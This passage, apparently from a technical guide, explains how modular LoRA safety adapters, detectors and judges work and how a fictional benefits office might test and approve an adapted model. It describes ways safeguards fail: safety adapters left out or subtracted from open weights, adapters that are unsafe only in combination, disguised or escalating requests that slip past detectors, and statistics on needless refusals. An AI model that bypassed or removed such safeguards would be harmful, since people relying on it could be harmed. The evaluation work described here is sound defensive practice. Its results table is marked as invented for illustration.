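Pairs still matter when one adapter uses another's output. Each order counts separately, so twelve adapters have 132 possible handovers, but a real application uses only a few. If the office's assistant rewrites a question, checks whether the guidance contains the answer and then adds citations to its reply, the office should test that whole sequence. The tests should include errors in early steps, to see whether later steps catch them.

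An operator can't test every mixture if the gate can combine adapters in any proportion. The operator can limit the gate to two adapters, record the mixtures that real requests produce, and test the most common and most extreme ones. If a single adapter would work almost as well for the application, it would be much easier to approve.

### Signatures, origin and tests of the combined model

Before testing an adapter, the office needs to know that it has the right file. IBM signs the Granite Switch files by publishing a code that only the holder of its signing identity could have produced for those exact files. A free tool checks the code, and the check fails if anyone has changed a weight since the signing. A signature confirms who released the model and that it is unaltered, but not that it is safe.

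A familiar name or description doesn't establish where a model's weights came from, because anyone can copy it. For example, a personal account on Hugging Face hosts *Granite Switch 4.1 3B Preview*, a copy of IBM's 3B model. Its description is nearly the same as IBM's but has no section on signing. Nothing indicates a problem with this copy.

IBM's signature also stops matching once the office adds its own adapter. The office should verify the original files, build the combined model, test it and then sign the result itself. For each adapter, it should record who trained it, on what data and for which version of the base model. vLLM can display an adapter's parent model, but it only shows what the operator entered when starting the server.

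vLLM can also load adapters while it is running, including from a public repository, and replace one with a new version under the same name. Its guide warns against loading adapters this way in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. Where a team does need it, the logs should record a fingerprint of each adapter file (a short code computed from its contents), because the name alone won't reveal that the weights have changed.

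All these checks examine one file at a time. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, March 2026) reports that adapters judged safe individually can be unsafe when combined. A team that mixes or merges adapters should therefore allow only combinations it has tested and configure the server to reject the rest.

The tests should use the same router, system prompt and server settings as the system that users will reach. vLLM has an option that applies adapters to only some of the model's matrices, so an adapter could be tested in one form and deployed in another. For models that divide their layers into many specialised parts, one wrong setting can make vLLM load an adapter's weights into the wrong places, and the model then produces nonsense with no error message. Running a short set of ordinary and harmful requests each time the server starts would catch such mistakes before they affect a claimant.

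## Putting safety behaviour in its own adapter

Suppose someone discovers that the benefits office's assistant will write a fake doctor's letter if the user calls it a template. If the safe behaviour were in its own adapter, the office could fix this by retraining that adapter, without changing the base model or the task adapters trained on it.

A safety adapter could also act only on risky requests. A claimant asking about a rent rise would get the base model's ordinary answer, so the office would avoid most of the alignment tax. How well this works depends largely on how accurately the system recognises risky requests.

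### Disentangled Safety Adapters

Krishna and colleagues designed Disentangled Safety Adapters (DSA) to combine the advantages of guardrail models and alignment training. A separate guardrail model, which checks requests or answers and blocks the unsafe ones, is easy to update on its own, but one as large as the base model doubles the computation. Alignment training adds no computation when the model runs, but the safety behaviour is then harder to update on its own. DSA take the base model's activations as input but, unlike a LoRA, leave them unchanged.

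#### The detector

As the base model processes a request, its activations come to contain a lot of information about what the request means. The DSA detector takes these activations as input and returns a score for how unsafe the text is. The simplest version is a linear classifier on one layer. The best version is a miniature copy of the base model that runs beside it and receives activations from every layer. The copy's own activation vectors are one sixteenth as long as the base model's.

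Krishna and colleagues measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a random harmful example gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. With Qwen2.5 7B as the base, the miniature network scored 0.93 at detecting unsafe requests and 0.88 at detecting factual errors in summaries. A separate guardrail with 25 million parameters scored 0.90 and 0.61, and one with 7 billion scored 0.90 and 0.88. The miniature network matched or beat the larger guardrail on both tasks, while adding only 0.77% to the base model's arithmetic and about 5% to its running time.

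Asking the base model whether a request was harmful gave an AUC of 0.76, much worse than training a detector. The linear classifier reached 0.90 on unsafe requests, so a team that only needs to screen requests could start with that and skip the more complicated network.

#### Mixing two sets of scores

A second adapter changes the answers. For each possible next token, the base model produces one raw score and the safety adapter produces another. DSA mixes them and turns the result into probabilities:

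p = softmax( λ z_base + (1 − λ) z_adapter )

Here z_base and z_adapter are the two lists of scores, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. At λ = 1 the output is the base model's, and at λ = 0 it comes only from the adapter.

Suppose a harmful request has two likely openings, "Sure" and "I", where "I" begins a refusal. The base model scores them 4 and 1, which gives "I" a probability of 5%. The adapter scores them 0 and 5, which alone would give "I" 99%. The mixed scores weight the base model by λ and the adapter by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5 they are 2 and 3, and the probability of "I" is 73%. At λ = 0.8 it falls to 20%. The operator can change λ at any time without retraining.

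Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, explain why mixing scores is a sensible way to adjust the strength of alignment. As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal aligned model gives an answer a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), where β is the penalty for moving away from the base model. Mixing in a share s of the aligned model's scores gives

π₀^(1−s) · (π₀ · exp(r/β))^s = π₀ · exp(s·r/β)

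This is what training with a penalty of β/s would have produced, so using the adapter at half strength is like having trained with twice the penalty. The equivalence is exact for whole answers and approximate when the model mixes scores one token at a time.

Even so, a developer should test every strength the system will use. Zhu and colleagues trained a similar adapter on Qwen2.5 7B to make it a better conversational assistant, then increased the adapter's strength from half to double. The score for the first reply in a conversation rose from 8.17 to 8.51 out of 10, but the score for the second fell from 7.53 to 5.58.

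Zhu and colleagues put their adapter at the bottom of the model, so every later layer has to process two versions of the text, which takes more memory and slows the server. Krishna and colleagues avoided this with two other designs. One is a small side network that corrects the base model's scores and adds 0.72% to the computation. The other duplicates the last two layers and trains a LoRA on the duplicates, which adds 6.28%.

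#### Turning the adapter on for flagged requests

In the full system, the detector sets λ for each request. If it classifies the request as safe, λ is 1 and the user gets the base model's answer. Otherwise λ is lower, and in the main results it is 0.

Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr 7B, an open model from 2023. They trained the safety adapters with DPO on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and trained an ordinary LoRA on the same data as a baseline. MT-Bench measures conversation quality out of 10, and MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. StrongREJECT measures how much a model helps with harmful requests, so lower is safer. The JailbreakBench column gives the number of safe responses to 100 harmful requests.

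| Version of Zephyr 7B | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.07 | 51.20% | 0.58 | 15 |
| LoRA, always on | 6.37 | 45.99% | 0.04 | 66 |
| Duplicated layers, flagged requests only | 7.07 | 50.15% | 0.11 | 55 |
| Side network, flagged requests only | 6.89 | 48.69% | 0.04 | 74 |

The side network matched the LoRA on StrongREJECT and kept 98% of the base model's MT-Bench score, while the LoRA kept 90%. The side network's lead on JailbreakBench was eight requests out of 100, which could be due to chance. The duplicated layers preserved ability best but gave less protection.

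Without the detector, the side network acted on every request, and its best setting reduced the StrongREJECT score by only 45% while lowering the MT-Bench score by 9%. A stronger setting would have made ordinary conversation much worse. With the detector, the side network could act at full strength on flagged requests without affecting the others.

The MMLU results also give a minimum for how often the detector wrongly flagged harmless questions. Any question the detector doesn't flag gets exactly the base model's answer, so the side network could lose points only on flagged questions. A loss of 2.5 points therefore means the detector flagged at least 2.5% of these harmless exam questions.

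#### Limits of the Apple results

Krishna and colleagues chose Zephyr because its developers had given it no explicit safety training. The experiment therefore shows that an adapter can supply safety that an old 7-billion-parameter model lacks, but not how much it would add to a current aligned model. The best version still gave unsafe responses to 26 of the 100 harmful requests.

In this set-up, the detector sees only the request. If a harmless-looking request leads to a harmful answer, the safety adapter stays off.

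Krishna and colleagues warn that a badly tested classifier could make the system less safe or introduce new biases. For example, a classifier that had learned to associate certain nationalities with crime would send more questions from claimants of those nationalities to the safety adapter. Those claimants would get worse answers than everyone else, and testing the base model or the safety adapter alone would not reveal the fault.

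### What detector errors cost

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful. The detector catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It therefore misses 20 harmful requests, which the assistant handles without the safety adapter, and flags 490 harmless ones. Of the 670 requests it flags, only 180, or 27%, are harmful.

The harm from the 490 false alarms depends on how the adapter handles harmless questions. If it still answers them well, most claimants won't notice, but if it refuses half of them, 245 people with legitimate questions get no answer.

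The harm from the 20 missed requests depends on the base model. An aligned base model that refuses 90% of harmful requests would carry out two of them. Zephyr, which responded safely to only 15 of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, would carry out about 17. Both estimates assume that the detector and the base model make unrelated mistakes. They probably fail on many of the same requests, because the detector works from the base model's activations, and a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other. People who want a harmful answer will also keep rewording the request until it gets through, so a 90% detection rate on ordinary test requests is weak evidence of how well the system withstands a determined attacker.

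A high AUC doesn't guarantee error rates as good as those in the example. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested linear detectors on the same collection of unsafe requests that Krishna and colleagues used. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.92, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the detectors caught only 37 to 42% of the harmful ones. For the office, that would mean 98 false alarms and about 120 missed requests. A team buying or building a detector should ask for both error rates at the threshold it will use.

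Training an adapter can also change those rates. Shire and Kim kept a detector and its threshold fixed while they trained LoRA adapters on Mistral 7B. In the worst-affected layer, the false-alarm rate was 1.4 times its target after 100 steps on Alpaca's everyday instructions, and more than ten times its target after 100 steps on either of two safety datasets. A safety LoRA can therefore disturb the detector that is supposed to control it. Replacing the base model can also disturb a detector; one update raised false alarms from 1.01% to 15.12% but barely changed the AUC.

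The office's four-line adapter would also change the activations that a detector reads. The office could set the detector's threshold with that adapter switched on, or run the detector on the request before any adapter acts. The second option takes little extra computation with Activated LoRA.

### Scaling the adapter by risk

A switch treats a request just below the threshold as completely safe. Krishna and colleagues suggest making the adapter's strength depend smoothly on the detector's score, and *CLEAR* (2026), a paper from August, does this with a safety LoRA. Each adapted matrix computes

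h' = (W + gΔW)h

where h is the input and g is a risk score between 0 and 1. At g = 0.2, the model applies a fifth of the update.

The model first processes the prompt with the adapter off. A small network, the gate, averages the activations from three layers and turns them into g, the adapter's strength. The model then processes the prompt again with the adapter at strength g, and keeps the same g for the whole answer. Processing the prompt twice takes extra time, but the safety adapter can't affect the activations the gate uses.

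*CLEAR* trains the adapter only on harmful prompts paired with safe responses. The gate learns from harmless prompts as well, including harmless ones that look suspicious and harmful ones in disguise. One part of its training loss compares pairs of prompts:

max( 0, m − (g_harmful − g_harmless) )

With m = 0.7, a harmful prompt scored at 0.8 and a harmless one scored at 0.3 give a loss of 0.2, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Gemma 2 2B needlessly refused 14.4% of harmless prompts when its gate was trained without this loss or the extra weight on confusing prompts, compared with 9.6% with the full method.

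These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was already an aligned model:

| Method | Harmful requests carried out | Harmless prompts refused | School maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Full safety training | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Safety LoRA, always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |

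CLEAR kept most of the maths ability that the other methods lost, and refused fewer harmless prompts. It had no advantage on the exam questions. On Gemma, it carried out none of the harmful requests, but raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 4.8% to 9.6%. The always-on LoRA refused 4.4% of harmless prompts.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from recognising risk. When *CLEAR* repeated the experiment on four Qwen2.5 models, the average gap in g between harmful and harmless prompts was 0.09 for the one with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.24 for the one with 7 billion. The adapter must therefore have acted at fairly similar strengths on both kinds of prompt, yet harmful compliance still fell to 2% or less and maths scores hardly changed. Perhaps an adapter applied to every request at a fixed, lower strength would have done nearly as well. The comparison LoRA always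 ran at full strength, so the results can't rule this out.

*CLEAR* acknowledges that a harmful prompt with a low score can bypass the adapter. The experiments also cover only small models and single questions. In a long conversation, a user could begin innocently and become more explicit, so the system would need to update the score as the conversation continues.

### Correcting an answer after the model writes it

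*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for harm after the base model has written its answer as usual. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Santa Cruz, presented it in September. A router puts the answer into one of seven classes: general harm, profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence or no harm. If the answer falls into one of the six harm classes, the matching adapter rewrites it.

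The router and the six correcting adapters are all activated LoRAs. A team can add a seventh adapter, such as one for unlawful benefits advice, without retraining the other six, but it has to retrain the router. The system can also catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, which a detector that reads only requests would miss. But the user either waits until the router has checked the whole answer or sees the harmful version first.

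Campbell and colleagues trained the system on Granite 3.3 models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. The router's F1 score was above 80% on three public datasets. It beat the prompted models in the comparison, though Gemma 12B roughly matched it on two of the datasets. The 2-billion-parameter router was nearly as good as the larger one, so the results make a strong case for training a small adapter.

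The case for the correcting adapters is much weaker. Two larger models judged whether each corrected answer was better than the harmful original. On the SafeRLHF dataset, one judge preferred the ordinary 2-billion-parameter Granite model's corrections 98.7% of the time, averaged over the six harms. The specialised adapters, tested one by one, scored the same. The complete system, with the router choosing the adapter, scored only 91.3%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 98.5%, 98.7% and 87.8%, in the same order.

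The drop probably comes from answers that went to the wrong adapter. An answer can also contain both bias and a threat of violence, and the system corrects only one harm at a time. An ordinary Granite model can rewrite harmful answers just as well when given a written instruction, so a developer could keep the trained router and leave the rewriting to the base model.

The test was also fairly easy, because the corrected answer only had to beat a harmful one. A bland reply that ignored the user's question could win. Campbell and colleagues note that the adapters may neglect relevance.

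### Separate modules for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, go further and divide alignment into separate low-rank modules for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, each trained on its own dataset. In their system, TrinityX, all three modules act on every request. At each layer, a router assigns a weight to each module, and the model adds the modules' outputs in those proportions. Extra terms in the training loss keep these weights from changing abruptly.

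This is attractive on paper, because a developer could improve honesty without touching harmlessness. The measured results suggest that the parts still compete. Kashyap and colleagues summarise performance as

(helpfulness + honesty − unsafe answers) / 3

with all three in percent. On Llama 2 7B, the full system scored 55.1 and its main rival, H³Fusion, scored 31.0. Yet TrinityX gave unsafe answers to 30.0% of the test prompts, compared with 28.8% for H³Fusion. An honesty score of 98.7%, against 41.7% for the rival, more than made up for this in the average.

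The same happened between two versions of TrinityX. The final version's average rose from 48.8 to 55.1, but its unsafe answers also rose, from 22.9% to 30.0%. An office that approved the version with the best average would have chosen the less safe model. It should first set a maximum for unsafe answers, then compare averages only among the versions that meet it.

Some of the figures also look doubtful. In one table, the Llama model trained for honesty gave unsafe answers only 2.1% of the time, while the one trained for harmlessness did so 23.1% of the time. The other three honesty-trained models all gave unsafe answers at least 31% of the time. This makes it hard to rely on the system's reported advantage.

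### A safety adapter that is always on

A safety adapter doesn't need a detector if it barely reduces the model's abilities. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that such an adapter may be possible for reasoning models. They used three DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that were strong at reasoning but weak at refusing harmful requests. They trained the models on harmful requests paired with refusals. Training all the weights made the models much safer but lowered their scores in maths, science and programming. Training a rank-1 LoRA on the MLP matrices made them about as safe and kept most of their reasoning ability.

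The adapter could be smaller still. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapting one of the three MLP matrices in each layer was enough. Adapting only sixteen middle layers out of 48 gave nearly the same balance of safety and reasoning as adapting all of them, and a better balance than adapting sixteen early or late layers.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified linear model. The safety examples contain faint traces of the inputs that reasoning depends on, and these traces have no bearing on the correct refusal. Full training therefore learns to ignore them, which erases the reasoning ability. A low-rank update has too few directions to erase much. The loss of the original ability is at most about

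C · Δ / D

where C is the loss if the ability disappears completely, Δ is the adapter's rank beyond what safety requires, and D is roughly the number of directions over which the ability is spread. Suppose rank 1 is enough for safety and the developer uses rank 4, so Δ is 3. If D is 100, the model loses at most about 3% of C. If D is 10, it could lose 30%.

The theory predicts that the method will work less well when the ability it has to preserve is simpler than reasoning. Consistent with this, LoRA did not achieve a good balance between safety and usefulness on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained only to follow instructions. But that model was also much smaller than the others, so its size could be the reason.

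The always-on LoRA in *CLEAR* lowered Llama 3 8B's school maths score by more than eight points, which seems to contradict Xue and Mirzasoleiman. That adapter had rank 8, acted on attention matrices instead of MLP matrices, and changed an instruction-following model, so any of these differences could explain the drop. A developer with a large alignment tax should try a very small adapter on the MLP matrices before building a detector, because the adapter is far less work and has fewer ways to fail.

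Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested safety only with plain harmful requests. They left out jailbreaks, which they expect other defences to handle, so a model with the adapter might still comply with a disguised request. The models still answered ordinary problems in the reasoning tests, but those tests contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a developer would have to test for needless refusals separately.

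### The case for and against separable safety

The strongest practical argument for a separate adapter is that it is quick to train. Krishna and colleagues typically trained a detector for a 7-billion-parameter model in two to three hours, and a safety adapter in 15 to 25 hours, each on one machine. If the office's detector missed requests for fake letters, staff could add examples, retrain it and test it within a day or two. If the new version flagged too many harmless requests, they could restore the old one.

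Safety behaviour is also easier to inspect when it has its own adapter. The office can record the risk score for each request, and can run the same request with the adapter on and off to see what the adapter changed. When a claimant complains about a refusal, staff can tell whether the refusal came from the safety adapter or the base model. They can't make this comparison with an ordinary aligned model. A school and a clinic could also share a base model and use different safety adapters.

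But a safety adapter that an operator can switch off may be missing when it is needed. If a server restarts with the wrong settings and loads the task adapters without the safety adapter, its answers will be as fluent as before, so people may not notice until someone receives a harmful one. A server that runs only one adapter at a time would also leave out a safety LoRA whenever the four-line adapter was selected. The office would then have to combine the two adapters and test the combination, or use a design like DSA that works on the output scores.

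Deliberate removal is a bigger problem if other people have the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that malicious users of open-weight models can reverse earlier safety training and delete code meant to prevent harmful uses. Reversing training requires data, computing and some skill, while leaving out an adapter requires none of these. Kashyap and colleagues even present it as an advantage that a developer can remove an unwanted behaviour by subtracting a module. Anyone with the files could subtract the harmlessness module in the same way.

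Safety adapters are also harder to update when the weights are open. A company that hosts its own model can give all its users a new safety adapter at once. As the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, an update to an open-weight model helps only where downstream developers choose to install it. A supplier that publishes an unsafe base model with a separate safety adapter would have to rely on every downstream developer to install the adapter and keep it current.

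Safety behaviour still depends on the model's general ability when it is stored in a separate file. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the two overlap in the weights, and every design here relies on the base model to interpret the request. If the base model misinterprets a slang term for a weapon, the detector reading its activations will probably miss it too.

### Keeping some safety in the base model

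A base model that relies completely on an adapter for safety has nothing to fall back on if the adapter fails. *CLEAR* provides some evidence that the base model's own safe behaviour matters even when the adapter is working. It added a safety adapter to Llama 3 8B Instruct and to a version of Alpaca 7B with weaker safety training. Both then carried out only 0.5% of the main set of harmful requests. They still differed widely on the unsafe prompts in another test, where the Llama model's refusals rose from 88.5% to 92.5% and the Alpaca model's from 26% to only 46%. That test recognised refusals by their opening words, so it may have missed some safe answers.

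*SafeRI* (2026) describes a safety LoRA for models that process images as well as text. A detector checks the model's internal state before each token and turns the adapter on for the next stretch of text if the answer starts to become unsafe. If the base model is already refusing, the detector can leave the adapter off. The base model's own refusals deal with obvious cases, leaving the adapter to handle those that get past them.

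Developers can also keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by filtering harmful topics out of its pretraining data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this may prevent misuse of open-weight models more robustly than changes that later training can undo. Leaving out an adapter can't restore knowledge that the model never had. But filtering wouldn't prevent the fake doctor's letter, because writing a letter is an ordinary ability.

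*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) makes a similar argument about robots that can hurt people. Aligning the model improves its typical behaviour, but can't replace a check before each movement that the model can't bypass. Add-ons outside the model usually cover only one kind of danger. If the office's assistant could approve payments, the equivalent check would be a program that enforces the payment limit whatever the model writes.

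The drawback of putting safety in the base model is the alignment tax on every request. If an office starts with an aligned model, that tax is already built in, and adding a safety adapter won't remove it. The adapter is still useful for covering gaps, such as the fake letters or refusals that the four-line adapter has weakened. Neither Krishna and colleagues nor *CLEAR* tested a safety adapter alongside a task adapter, so the office would have to test the combination itself.

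If a company trains its own base model, it makes sense to keep refusals of seriously harmful requests in that model, so that they remain if an adapter fails to load, and to put rules that change often or differ between customers in adapters. The server should not start without the safety adapter, and should treat a request as risky if the detector returns no score.

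## Testing and approving an adapted model

The benefits office has an adapter that writes its four-line answers, and somebody now has to decide whether claimants can use it. A high score for the adapted model isn't enough, because another option might do as well with less risk. The office therefore gives the same prompts and the same retrieved guidance to four systems:

1. the base model with one sentence describing its job
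2. the base model with the best instructions and examples the office can write
3. the adapted model with the instructions it will have in use
4. a current general model with instructions written for it

If the second and third systems have the same instructions, the difference between them shows what training changed. The first shows how much the instructions contribute, and the fourth shows whether a better model would make the adapter unnecessary.

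### The tests

| Test | Prompts | What the office counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim questions, including overpayments | 400 | Answers that are right in all four lines |
| Ordinary requests, such as translating a letter | 300 | Answers staff would accept |
| Harmful requests | 800 | Requests carried out |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 400 | Needless refusals |
| Open questions unrelated to benefits | 400 | Misaligned answers |
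| Long conversations | 60 | Conversations with a serious failure |

Half of the harmful requests and half of the open questions ask for the four-line format, where emergent misalignment is most likely to appear.

Each long conversation has about twenty messages. In some, the user moves gradually from a lawful question about savings to a request for help hiding them. In others, the claimant corrects a date halfway through or mentions suicide near the end. The office's training examples were mostly single questions, so the adapter learned little from them about how to behave many messages into a conversation.

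The office should also count missing answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) traced one model's missing answers to repetition, which occurred when the model always chose the most likely next token. With ordinary random sampling, it answered 97.1% of the prompts, even with a tighter length limit. Counting the missing answers as refusals would have made the model look safer than it was.

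### How a safety score can mislead

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) examined how far such scores can be trusted. They argue that earlier studies chose their training settings arbitrarily, and that a fair test should use the version of the model a practitioner would pick, which is usually the one that does the task best.

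Researchers trained LoRA adapters for four small instruction-tuned models on five harmless datasets. For each pairing of model and dataset, they tried ranks 16 and 64, applied the adapters to either two of the attention matrices or all the matrices, and made five passes over the data. A program can check the answers in every dataset except Alpaca.

They then gave the models 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise harmful content, classified each answer as harmful or not. A second classifier, from SORRY-Bench, assessed whether the answer complied with the request. They also measured perplexity as a sign of incoherence. Perplexity is higher when a language model, here the old GPT-2, predicts a text less well.

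These are the shares of answers that Llama Guard called harmful, for the adapter with the best task score in each case:

| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with worked reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
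| True-or-false reading questions (BoolQ) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Training on harmless data increased measured harm in some cases and reduced it in others. Harm generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. Vishnubhotla and colleagues can't yet explain this pattern.

#### Incoherent answers

The two highest figures, 48.7% and 35.8%, come largely from mistakes by the judge, Llama Guard. Every correct answer in the ARC dataset is a single letter, and the Qwen models trained on it often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard called many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter gives the user no help. When a user who claimed to have killed a friend asked how to destroy the evidence, a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard called that unsafe as well.

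The office should therefore score coherence separately. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60, carries out 5 and answers 35 with a stray letter. It carried out 5% of all requests, but 7.7% of the 65 it answered coherently. The 35 stray letters show that the model can't hold a normal conversation, but not what it would do if the user found a prompt format it could answer coherently.

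Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity would reveal garbled text, but a fluent answer to the wrong question could still score well, so having a person or a second model check whether each answer responds to the request would help. They also suggest rewriting harmful prompts in the format of the adapter's task, as the office does with its four lines.

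#### Conclusions that depend on the benchmark and the judge

The Alpaca-trained models, which answer in ordinary sentences, generally had a higher compliance rate than harmfulness rate. A model can respond to a harmful request with safe information, which one judge counts as compliance and the other as harmless. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, harmfulness often fell over the five passes while compliance rose.

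The choice of prompts could also reverse the result. After training on school maths, Llama 3.1 8B was much less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench, but more harmful on a set of unambiguously harmful prompts from another collection, BeaverTails. A team that used only one of these sets would have reported a clear improvement or a clear decline, depending on which it used.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also corrected their adapters with Safe LoRA. On Llama 3.1 8B trained on maths, the safest corrected version reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but maths accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. Another version is the better choice because it reduced harmful answers to 3.2% and kept 67.8% accuracy. On Qwen3 8B trained on science reasoning, however, the correction made the model less accurate and more harmful.

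The study covers only English and models of up to 8 billion parameters. It uses XSTest as one of its four prompt collections but leaves out the 250 harmless prompts that test for needless refusals. The office needs prompts of that kind, and some in the other languages its claimants use.

### Choosing and checking the judges

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve sets of instructions that defined harm in the same way, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each of them to judge six models' answers to 400 prompts. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending only on the instructions. The copyright category varied by 39.6 percentage points, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from cases where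 people would also disagree about what counts as harmful. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording was the most accurate.

When the judge changes, large differences between models are more stable than the rates themselves. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 as the safest under almost every wording, while models in the middle changed rank. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* found that its judges disagreed about absolute rates but ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. The office can therefore compare its four systems if it uses the same judge and instructions for all of them, but it shouldn't compare its own 3% with a 3% from another paper.

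An automatic judge may also fail to apply the office's own rules. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave automatic judges altered definitions of safety and found that most couldn't adapt. If the office allows detailed explanations of what counts as hidden income, a judge may still mark them as harmful. Before relying on a judge, staff should label a few hundred answers themselves and check how often its labels match theirs.

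Even a small error rate in the judge matters when harmful answers are rare. If 1% of answers are harmful, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the safe answers, the measured rate of harmful answers is about 3%. With 800 prompts, the judge flags about 24 answers, of which 8 are harmful, and staff can read all 24 in an hour.

The office uses two judges from different developers. Neither graded its training data, because a model that helped to shape the answers may favour them. Staff read every answer that either judge flags and a random 100 that both judges pass, without knowing which system wrote each one.

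### How many prompts

Suppose the adapted model carries out none of 300 harmful requests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 prompts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. When there are no failures, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n, so 60 conversations without a failure still allow a rate of up to about 5%.

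Detecting a change takes more prompts than people tend to expect. To compare two models with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts for each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a rise from 1% to 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 764. A slightly more careful formula gives about 770, so the office uses 800 harmful requests. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300.

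Giving every system the same prompts can reduce these numbers, because the office can then look only at the prompts where two systems' results differ. If the adapted model fails everywhere the base model does and also on another 2% of prompts, about 390 prompts are enough. The office can't know in advance that the failures will overlap this way, so it plans for 800.

Asking 100 prompts eight times each is a poor substitute for asking 800 different prompts. Repetition shows how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary, as Fraser and colleagues found they do, but the test still covers only 100 kinds of request. None of these calculations accounts for a determined attacker.

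### Limits and the decision

The office writes down its limits before anyone sees the results, when nobody yet has a favourite to defend. Compared with the base model using the same instructions, the adapted model must:

- answer at least 10 percentage points more claim questions correctly
- lose no more than 5 points on ordinary requests
- raise the harmful-compliance rate by less than 2 points, even at the top of the 95% confidence interval
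- raise needless refusals by no more than 2 points

The third limit uses the top of the interval. Otherwise, a bad model could pass because the test was too small to detect the difference.

The office also names three failures that no gain on claim questions can offset: giving a suicidal claimant no emergency contact, revealing another person's claim, and giving real help with violence. One confirmed case of any of these stops the release, even if every average is within its limit.

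The results below are invented for illustration:

| Test | Base model | Base with instructions | Adapted model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim questions right | 41% | 74% | 89% | 91% |
| Ordinary requests answered well | 86% | 85% | 83% | 95% |
| Harmful requests carried out (of 800) | 10 | 8 | 25 | 3 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 400) | 16 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Misaligned answers (of 400) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
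| Conversations with a serious failure (of 60) | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The adapter easily meets the task limit. The loss of 2 points on ordinary requests is too small to distinguish from chance with 300 prompts. But the harmful-compliance rate rises by 2.1 points, from 1.0% to 3.1% (95% interval for the increase, 0.7 to 3.5 points), so the adapter fails the third limit. It also refuses fewer harmless requests, which suggests that training made it more likely to answer requests of every kind. If 200 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, it would carry out about six of them instead of two.

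Reading the conversations reveals a worse failure, in which a claimant mentions suicide in her twelfth message and the adapted model replies with a rule and a deadline. This failure alone rules out releasing this version to the public.

The office has three options. It could let only caseworkers use the adapter, to draft replies that a person then checks. This keeps much of the benefit, but staff in a hurry may approve a wrong deadline. It could retrain the adapter, since both faults plausibly come from the training data, which has too few kinds of refusal and no conversations in which distress appears late. Or it could use the general model, which did at least as well on every test.

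If the office can lawfully send claimants' data to the general model's supplier at an acceptable price, it should do that and drop the adapter. In this example it can't, so it gives the adapter to caseworkers, keeps the base model with instructions for the public, and retrains.

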